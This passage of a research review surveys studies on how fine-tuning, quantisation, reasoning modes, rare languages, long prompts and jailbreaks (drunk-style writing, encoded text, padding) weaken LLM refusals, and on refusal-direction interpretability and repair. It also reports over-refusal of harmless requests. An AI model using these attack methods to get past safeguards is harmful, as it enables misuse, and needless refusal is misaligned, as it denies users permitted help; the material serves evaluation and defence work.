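The main version of the patch raised the Llama group's average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the parent's 55.8. Acceptance of harmless requests fell by 2.1 points, and general ability stayed the same. The patch raised the Qwen group's safety score by 3.5 points, although fine-tuning had not lowered its average. It also raised the scores of the two parents, so it seems to make models refuse more in general, whether or not fine-tuning had made them less safe.

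A stronger version raised the Qwen group's resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points, but the share of harmless requests the models accepted fell from 26.3% to 4.6%. Even the milder version lowered the average of all four scores in three of the eight Llama models. An older method, RESTA, which adds a whole set of weight changes instead of one direction per block, improved the Llama average by the same 2.3 points and slightly increased acceptance of harmless requests.

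The size of these gains is uncertain because it depends on the judges. Scoring the same replies with a single judge could turn the safety gain in the small models into a loss. Han and Takahashi also could not find an internal measurement that identified which derivatives needed repair. The similarity between a derivative's refusal direction and its parent's correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how much worse the derivative had become. They advise companies to test each model with and without the patch before releasing it.

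### Medical, legal and financial models

Medical models are a good test because buyers may assume that a specialist model is more careful. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese. Each conversation led the model step by step towards breaking a guideline of the Japan Medical Association. Two language models scored the replies from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

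Two of the medical models were fine-tuned from Qwen3 models, so they can be compared with the unmodified versions. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its medical version, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. The 32B model scored 6.40 and its medical version 4.85. The larger medical model still scored higher than the smaller one, but the gap shrank from 0.80 to 0.35. A hospital that chose the 32B medical model because the unmodified version had scored well would have got a less safe model than the unmodified 8B one. However, both medical models come from the same publisher, so they amount to little more than one case.

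A wider comparison by Nakao and Takemoto (2026), *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found no consistent effect. They put 72 models in control of a simulated robot in a patient's room, including 14 that were medical versions of other models in the test. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine, and counted the responses that broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

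Seven of the 14 medical models broke the principles less often than their general counterparts. The average difference was 3.4 points in favour of the medical models, which could easily be chance (p = 0.451). But the result depended on who had done the training, so the average is a poor guide to the safety of any one model. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion.

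The two medical studies don't contradict each other. The robot study did not include II-Medical, and it used single direct instructions, while the Japanese benchmark used gradual persuasion. Many of the general models in the robot study were also unsafe to begin with. Llama models, for example, broke the principles on 80.7% of instructions on average, so they had limited room to get worse.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) removed some of this uncertainty by training the specialist models under matched conditions. Paramkusham used LoRA to train TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on healthcare, legal or financial data. Each dataset had a clean version and one containing misleading statements, and each combination had three seeds. Paramkusham then sent the models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.

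TinyLlama refused nothing before training, so training could hardly make it refuse less. In Gemma and Llama, the attack success rate rose in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 3.3 points. The largest rise was in Gemma trained on clean healthcare data, from 1.5% to 11.8%. Gemma was still the safest in every case, followed by Llama and then TinyLlama, although healthcare training cut Gemma's lead over Llama from 7 points to 1.5. Refusal and truthfulness did not always improve or worsen together. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions rose by about 2 points after training on law or finance, but its attack success rate also rose in three of those four cases.

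An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama's attack success rate was 70% after legal training, but the keyword search had missed many refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. The corrected rate was 10.2%, compared with 8.5% before training. Abbas and colleagues had encountered the same flaw in their audit of quantised models.

Paramkusham also tried to protect refusal by mixing in examples from a well-known dataset of preferred replies. This raised Gemma's attack success rate after clean healthcare training by a further 44.7 points. Most of the preferred replies in that dataset are helpful answers, not refusals, and training on them alone raised Gemma's rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. A model card can therefore truthfully report training on "safety data" even if that data made the model less safe. These rates include every reply that isn't a recognisable refusal, so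 some of the increase may come from useless text.

### Models that reason before answering

A developer's later training stages can also make an earlier safety test out of date. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested this on OLMo 3, an open model family whose developer publishes copies from each stage. Its two main branches start from the same 7B base model. The "Instruct" branch answers directly, while the "Think" branch writes out its reasoning first. Each goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies.

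The table shows the share of final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, labelled unsafe.

| Stage | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The Instruct model's unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled after the point when it could first have been safety-tested. Its refusals weakened but did not disappear. With the base model as the reference, its retained share of the safety gained in supervised fine-tuning was about 84% on AILuminate and about 98% on SORRY-Bench. The Think branch was less safe at every matching stage, but its training data also differed, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

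Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison, because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues found that switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6B model, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7B, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4B and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8B. The 8B difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054). The team tested the 4B and 8B models only as 4-bit copies. When the judge also counted unsafe content in the written reasoning, the rate rose at all four sizes, by 5.2 to 13.4 points. The ranking of the four sizes stayed the same.

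Developers turn on reasoning to improve performance, so a safety test run with reasoning off can make a model look safer than it is with reasoning on, even though the model has lost no ability. The error can be small, since three of the four final-answer rates changed by less than 6 points.

Such tests are harder to interpret when a model leaves requests unanswered. VibeThinker-3B, a published reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-3B, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, but failing to finish an answer is not the same as refusing the request.

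In a separate test with 200 harmful requests and eight replies to each, 15.4% of VibeThinker's full responses were unsafe, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. Latif and colleagues then trained VibeThinker on only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. At each step they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, moved its weights towards those of the copies that behaved best, and then moved the weights slightly back towards their original values. The unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%. The result is promising but preliminary, because it comes from a single run, the same judge scored both the training and the test, and the team did not properly test whether the model refused harmless requests.

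### When a test of one model counts for another

The European Union has rules on when a developer may rely on earlier tests. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how they can comply. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to those providers, so the publishers of the small derivatives on Hugging Face almost certainly fall outside it.

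Providers who sign the code must carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. They "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate", and between full assessments they run lighter tests at points they choose. The chapter's examples of what to base those points on include the stage of development, user access and the computing power available when the model runs, but not numerical precision. However, the chapter does state that software and computing power can affect whether safeguards work, which would cover a reasoning mode like Qwen3's.

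The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also exempts signatories from some requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the model is already proven comparably safe, or the company could not find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says the comparison is based on similar benchmark performance and characteristics, such as architecture. Signatories also do not have to publish summaries of their safety documents for such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

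In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

There is a good argument for not repeating every assessment on every version of a model. Some of the most serious risks depend on what a model is able to do, such as giving expert help with a weapon. If a smaller or compressed model does no better than the original on tests of that ability, it probably can't give more dangerous help, even if it refuses less often. Repeating every expensive assessment would also leave evaluators less time for the models that most need testing.

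The argument fails where safety depends on the model refusing. Kadadekar's audit of quantised copies showed that benchmark scores equal to or below the original's are weak evidence that a copy still refuses. Similar architecture isn't good evidence either, because quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning leave the architecture unchanged. Every copy in the audit would have passed the architecture comparison, including the nine that refused less without losing quality.

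Campos's example also requires similar safeguards, which is more relevant, but the same training can have different effects on models of different sizes. With reasoning off, Qwen3's smallest model gave unsafe final answers 47.1% of the time, compared with 18.3% for its 8B model. MedGemma's medical training was associated with lower safety in the small model and higher safety in the large one. Among the open-weight models that Nakao and Takemoto tested, smaller ones generally broke the ethical principles more often. Safety results for the largest model in a family are therefore weak evidence about refusal in the smallest.

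All of this evidence comes from models far below the level the code is meant for. A company's most capable models may have much wider safety margins, as well as filters outside the model, so it is unclear how often the exemption would let through a model that had become less safe. A company could check its own model cheaply with a paired comparison like Kaya's, run with the precision and reasoning settings that customers will use, and claim similar safety only if the shift in refusals fell inside its equivalence margin.

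## Prompts that impair the model

A prompt can make a model perform worse without changing the weights, precision or settings that the developer tested. The same request may get a poorer answer if the user writes it in a language that was rare in the training data, places it among hundreds of pages of other text, or tells the model to write badly. Any user can do this, even with a commercial model that outsiders cannot compress.

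A prompt that impairs the model may also lower its refusal rate below the baseline. If it does, the model may be too impaired to give much harmful help.

### Drunk language

Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026), in *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, used three methods to make models write like people texting after drinking. The simplest was an instruction to answer in that style, and it was the only one that left the weights unchanged. The other two were fine-tuning on about 57,000 messages collected from two websites and reinforcement learning that rewarded text a classifier labelled as drunk.

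The table shows the attack success rate on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. A dash marks a combination that Shetty and colleagues could not test.

| Model | Instruction | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | 51% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 63% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | – |

The paper's tables compare these rates with those for other attacks, not with those for the plain requests, so they don't show how much each model's behaviour changed. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) reports that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 94% of the same requests in plain English. It therefore fulfilled at most 6% of them, compared with 76% under the drunk instruction. The two teams used different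 judges, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

How much harmful help the models gave is less clear. Shetty and colleagues told their judge to count a reply as a success if it showed willingness and offered some seemingly related information. When they asked the fine-tuned Llama-2 for a xenophobic speech, it began a speech that calls xenophobia and fascism "twin cancers", which they give as an example of a harmful reply. They argue that incoherent replies still matter because an attacker can ask a model to tidy them up, but tidying cannot supply missing information.

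Shetty and colleagues also did not test general ability, so the drunk instruction may have changed the models' style without making them less capable. Their control experiments suggest that style explains much of the effect. When told to answer normally but with many spelling and grammar mistakes, Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 44%, higher than with the drunk instruction, but GPT-3.5's rate was lower (26% compared with 45%). After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations with added typos, the rates were 40% for Llama-2, 50% for Llama-3.1 and 85% for Mistral. Compared with fine-tuning on drunk messages, the rate was 11 points lower for Llama-2, 13 points lower for Llama-3.1 and higher for Mistral. Shetty and colleagues attribute the effect to a combination of sloppy writing and loosened inhibition, which fits only some of these results.

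The privacy results are mixed too. The models read stories in which one character knows another's secret. When asked whether it was acceptable to pass the secret on, GPT-4 had an error rate of 6%, which rose to 54% under the drunk instruction and 75% after fine-tuning. But when asked to write a reply for one of the characters, unmodified GPT-4 leaked the secret every time, and the drunk versions leaked it slightly less often. Mistral's leak rate rose from 69% to 81% under the instruction and fell after either kind of training.

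Shetty and colleagues imitate the way drunk people write, and say they do not claim to model intoxication. Their results are therefore not evidence that a model's judgement fails the way a drunk person's does.

### Less common languages

Translation allows a better test because researchers can measure refusal and ability on the same items in every language. Al Sahili and colleagues did this for two models in English and 11 other languages. For six of those languages, the table shows the share of harmful JailbreakBench requests each model refused and the share of 100 mathematics problems it solved.

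| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, refused | Llama-3.1-8B, solved | Qwen2.5-7B, refused | Qwen2.5-7B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 87.0% | 38.4% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| Chinese | 87.0% | 36.4% | 92.0% | 70.7% |
| Arabic | 85.0% | 24.0% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 84.0% | 31.0% | 82.0% | 62.0% |
| Persian | 82.0% | 32.0% | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Turkish | 74.0% | 28.3% | 83.0% | 58.6% |

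Refusal rates and mathematics scores tended to fall together, but only loosely. Llama's mathematics score fell more in Arabic than in Turkish, yet its refusal rate fell by 9 points in Arabic and 20 in Turkish. Part of the apparent loss in mathematics may come from the limit on answer length, which cut off more answers in other languages than in English. No bilingual person had checked the translations.

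Qwen's larger problem was over-refusal. It refused 6.4% of safe but dangerous-sounding requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A test with only harmful requests would have shown Qwen nearly unchanged in Russian and Chinese, although it had become less helpful in both.

Requests written as jailbreaks gave the opposite result in some languages. In Bengali, Llama's refusal rate on these requests rose from 28.9% to 56.7%, and Qwen's rose from 18.9% to 60.0%. Translation may spoil a jailbreak's wording, much as small changes to the weights spoiled the optimised prompts in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

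Refusal drops much more in rarer languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the most common languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the rarest, which included Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the rarest group.

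That average covers very different cases. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. In Swahili, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests and 1.0% of harmless ones. Yet both models scored close to guessing on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%. Qwen scored 26.2% in Amharic and Gemma scored 28.9% in Swahili. A model with a score near guessing could therefore have lost almost all of its ability to refuse harmful requests, or almost none of it. Gemma could hardly have sorted the requests so well without understanding Swahili, so the knowledge test probably understates its ability.

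Aziz and colleagues found that the models' activations still contained information about harmfulness in many cases where the models failed to refuse. Poor understanding therefore cannot explain all the failures. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals but did not measure whether the other replies were useful.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scores the correctness of answers from 1 to 5, which gives some idea of how useful replies are in rare languages. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the average fell from 3.93 in common languages to 2.67 in rare ones. For one with 70 billion, it fell only from 4.60 to 4.01. If answers to harmful requests follow the same pattern, lost ability limits the harm much less in the larger model.

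The same paper reports attack success rates for seven open models, and all seven rates were higher in rare languages than in common ones. The safest and least safe models in common languages kept their ranks in rare ones, with rates rising from 0.8% to 1.2% and from 26.0% to 37.2%. But the second safest model went from 2.0% to 18.5% and became the second least safe, so its score in common languages predicted its safety in rare ones poorly.

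Other evaluations suggest that the language gap can be small or even reversed. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, refusals were especially common in less-resourced languages such as Odia and Punjabi. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to commercial models in nine languages and found that over-refusal was rare. GPT-4o declined none of the questions in English and 2% in Zulu, and the newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall.

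### Very long prompts

Long prompts are common in ordinary use because people give models whole reports and programs to read. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 harmful requests inside texts of up to 64,000 tokens and tested 15 models. They counted a reply as safe unless a judge decided it fully carried out the request.

With no added text, all 15 models were safe on every request. With 64,000 tokens added, they were still safe on 95% of requests on average, and 11 models scored 96% or more, so the baseline predicted most models' behaviour well. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which had the same perfect baseline but fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000.

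The models did much worse when they had to infer the harmful aim from the text. Across three versions of this test, they were safe on about 55% of requests with no added text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it. Lost ability doesn't explain this, because the models inferred harmless aims of the same kind with high accuracy. A baseline built from openly harmful requests doesn't measure how a model responds to a harmful aim it has to infer.

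Long prompts impair both an agent's ability to complete tasks and its refusal of harmful ones. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmless and harmful tasks that required software tools, padded with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. They used the easiest versions of the tasks, which all four models could complete without the padding.

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Its score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of the original. The extra refusals and the poorer performance together roughly account for the fall on harmful tasks. If the model attempts 60% of these tasks instead of 95%, and does half as well on those it attempts, its score should fall to about 32% of what it was. The model became less dangerous partly because it became less capable. Hadeliya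 and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals, and they question whether refusal rate is a useful safety measure in such cases.

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate instead fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract or to about half the original rate according to its main text. By then the model's score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero, so it could hardly have completed the harmful ones.

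DeepSeek-V3.1 is the more worrying case, although its results changed least. It lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks at the longest prompt length. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on the harmful tasks. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout. The team accessed three of the models through an intermediary service, so they could not rule out that safety filters outside the models affected the results.

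### The jailbreak tax

To find out whether lost ability limits harm, researchers need to measure the quality of answers as well as the number of refusals. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, proposed a measure for this:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

The accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answers. Suppose a model normally gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Under a jailbreak it still refuses 40 and answers 60, 36 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 60%. The tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%. This leaves out the 40 refusals, though, and the user gets only 36 right answers to the 100 questions.

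Even a high tax (the proportional loss in accuracy) may not offset the loss of refusals. If a prompt raises the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils from a to b, the amount of correct help still grows unless the tax is at least 1 − a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B under the drunk instruction, a is at most 6% and b is 76%, so the tax would have to be at least 92%. This calculation treats each request as a single question. In a task with many steps, one mistake can ruin the result, so a smaller tax might be enough.

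It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so Nikolić and colleagues used harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights refuse mathematics or biology questions, either through a standing instruction or, for the two smaller models, through fine-tuning. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the answers with those the models gave before they were made to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training to produce refusals, and reworded school mathematics problems to involve crimes and weapons. The baseline was its accuracy on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

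The jailbreaks' effect ranged from almost no loss of accuracy to a 92% loss. Claude lost up to 26% of its accuracy. Some jailbreaks restored the Llama models' full accuracy, so the training to refuse had not itself damaged their ability. Jailbreaks that worked equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a jailbreak's success rate did not predict the quality of the answers.

Jailbreaks did not clearly reduce accuracy more on harder questions. The most damaging jailbreak removed about 91% of the 70-billion-weight Llama's accuracy on school mathematics and just over 80% on the hardest competition problems. Translating the questions into another language removed more than 40% of the same model's accuracy on those competition problems. Larger models did not lose a smaller share of their accuracy either, which would be reassuring if it held for the most capable models.

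### More capable models lose less

This did not hold for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. The table gives both models' accuracy without a jailbreak and their average accuracy across all 28.

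| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP (biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

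Most of Opus's 7.7% average loss comes from the cloning questions, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. On the other four sets, the average loss was 3.5%. Even the cloning result is not very reassuring, because the jailbroken Opus still did better on those questions than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak (66.7%). An attacker cares about how good the answers are, and an impaired strong model can still give better ones than an unimpaired weaker model.

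The models' performance generally fell more on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helped most, and 12.0% on WMDP, where it hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, because there were only five sets of questions and the sets differed in other ways too. The pattern doesn't contradict the earlier finding about difficulty, because Nikolić and colleagues compared easier and harder mathematics, all of which requires reasoning.

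The two teams disagree about stronger models, and the choice of jailbreaks may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which required the model to decode disguised text before answering, and Opus 4.5 could read some codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Zhu's team also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Their measure also differs because it divides the right answers by all the questions, so a refusal counts as lost accuracy. In the invented example above, the loss by their measure would be 55% instead of 25%.

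In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, a developer might argue that jailbreaks are tolerable because they leave the model too impaired to help much with a weapon. Zhu and colleagues reject capability loss as a dependable safeguard. The loss shrinks as models improve, and attackers will choose jailbreaks that impair the model little, so the average loss across the 28 jailbreaks overstates the protection. One of the strongest reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count lost ability as protection unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

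The evidence comes from one family of models answering harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that harmful requests would show a similar loss of accuracy. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current safeguards, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

Capability loss may offer more protection when the model works as an agent. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets. They adapted these jailbreaks to agents in only one way, and a more skilled attacker might lose less capability. The loss also ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak, so a developer who relied on the average would have greatly overestimated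 the loss from the jailbreak that impaired the model least.

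## Evidence from inside the model and from deliberate stress tests

A model that fulfils a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and complied anyway. The reply can look the same in both cases, but the second fault might be easier to repair. Researchers try to tell the two apart by examining the model's activations as it processes the request.

### The refusal direction after compression

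At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The refusal direction r in that space is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, as in Han and Takahashi's patch.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to calculate a candidate direction r at every layer and at several token positions. They then used 32 more requests of each kind to choose the candidate with the strongest effect on behaviour. If removing the direction from the model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, refusal depends on that direction. If adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction is enough to cause refusal.

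To compare the directions r₁ and r₂ of two models, they used cosine similarity:

similarity = (r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

The result is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Both models in this study use a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions nearly always score within a few hundredths of zero.

Chhabra and Khalili compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct by quantisation and by pruning, which sets less important weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda pruning also uses sample text to select which weights to remove. The table gives each copy's similarity to the original and its attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests, sent plainly or with attack text added. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

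| Model | Compression | Similarity | ASR, plain | ASR, attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2 | 8-bit | 0.996 | – | – |
| Llama-2 | AWQ | 0.996 | – | – |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, safety text | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2 | Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3 | None | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3 | 8-bit | 0.990 | – | – |
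| Llama-3 | AWQ | 0.994 | – | – |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, safety text | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |

A single direction still controlled refusal in every copy. Quantisation left that direction almost unchanged, while pruning changed it. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this is why quantised models are safer than pruned ones, but they took the claim that quantised models are safer from earlier research and did not measure safety in their own copies.

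Their pruned copies also don't support using similarity as a measure of safety. In both model families, the Wanda copy whose direction was closer to the original's was more vulnerable to attack text. Two Llama-2 copies had almost the same similarity, 0.351 and 0.337, but one fulfilled 17% of the plain requests and the other 60%. Some of the low similarities may reflect where the team measured the direction, because in most pruned copies the most effective direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original.

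Similarity also doesn't measure length. If harmful requests moved a damaged model's activations only half as far along the refusal direction, the similarity would still be 1, but the model might refuse much less. This could explain why Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged even in quantised copies that had lost many of their refusals.

### Recognising danger without refusing

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, measured recognition of danger more directly, just before a model writes the first word of its reply. They used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an intermediate state makes the model ready to say later. At each layer they took the top 100 words and counted how many were on a fixed list of terms about refusal, risk and illegality. The recognition score is

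P(count for a random harmful prompt > count for a random harmless prompt)

A score of 0.5 means the counts don't separate the two kinds of prompt, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The 320 harmless prompts were chosen to sound alarming, so a model that only reacted to dangerous-sounding words would score poorly. The team compared the scores with how often an automated grader labelled replies to 313 harmful prompts as harmful.

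| Model | Recognition, 16-bit | Recognition, 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

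Recognition hardly changed at 8 bits, and at 4 bits it fell clearly only in Qwen3-1.7B, whose harmful replies became slightly less common. In three of the Qwen models, 4-bit quantisation also made words associated with compliance relatively more prominent on harmful prompts. None of the six models gave harmful replies more often at 4 bits than at 16, although Prosvirnin and colleagues call increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantised models. These results don't show whether the internal change is an early warning or a false alarm.

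Prosvirnin and colleagues distinguish three conditions: a model may detect danger and refuse, detect it but fail to refuse, or no longer detect it. The Qwen3-4B model with extra safety training seems to be in the second condition. However, its developer had trained it to offer safe alternatives instead of flat refusals. Its replies typically begin with a statement that the request is illegal, and the researchers think the grader mistook the longer answers that follow for harmful help.

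The model with its refusals removed seems to have stopped recognising dangerous requests, but this is uncertain too. The word list includes refusal terms, so removing the refusal direction could lower the score even if the model still recognised the danger. Prosvirnin and colleagues present the test as a screen to use before behavioural testing and say that passing it does not certify a model as safe.

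### Refusal before safety training

Yu and colleagues' results showed that base models refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, sent 100 harmful requests to three base models and to chat models made from them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused only 3% of harmless requests. Base models can therefore tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

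In two of the three families, Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, the base model used the same refusal direction as the chat model. Removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, and adding it increased them. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that already existed. The third base model, LLaMA-1-7B, also refused about half of the requests, but removing the direction did not stop these refusals.

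Modern base models may have learned to refuse from text written by chatbots. The developers of Gemma 2 filtered unsafe text out of its training data, and the next generation of Qwen learned partly from text generated by Qwen-1.5. LLaMA-1's training data predate ChatGPT, so its refusals can't have been copied from ChatGPT. Many of them, though, were claims that it did not understand or could not help.

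The refusal rate of a base model also depends on the prompt. In a discussion of the findings, one of the researchers reported that Pythia-12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a simple question-and-answer format. When the prompt first described a polite and helpful assistant, the model refused all of them, although often with a claim that it was incapable. A retained share that uses the base model's refusal rate as its zero point is therefore meaningful only if the prompt is well chosen.

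### Repair without retraining

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tried to repair five published models that other groups had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. They took the refusal direction r from the original chat model and used it to change some of the fine-tuned model's weights W:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

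Here α sets the strength of the change, and Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. This restriction is meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests without affecting responses to harmless ones. Han and Takahashi's patch was similar but had no such restriction. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | Harmful requests in its own field | Optimised attack text |
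|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |

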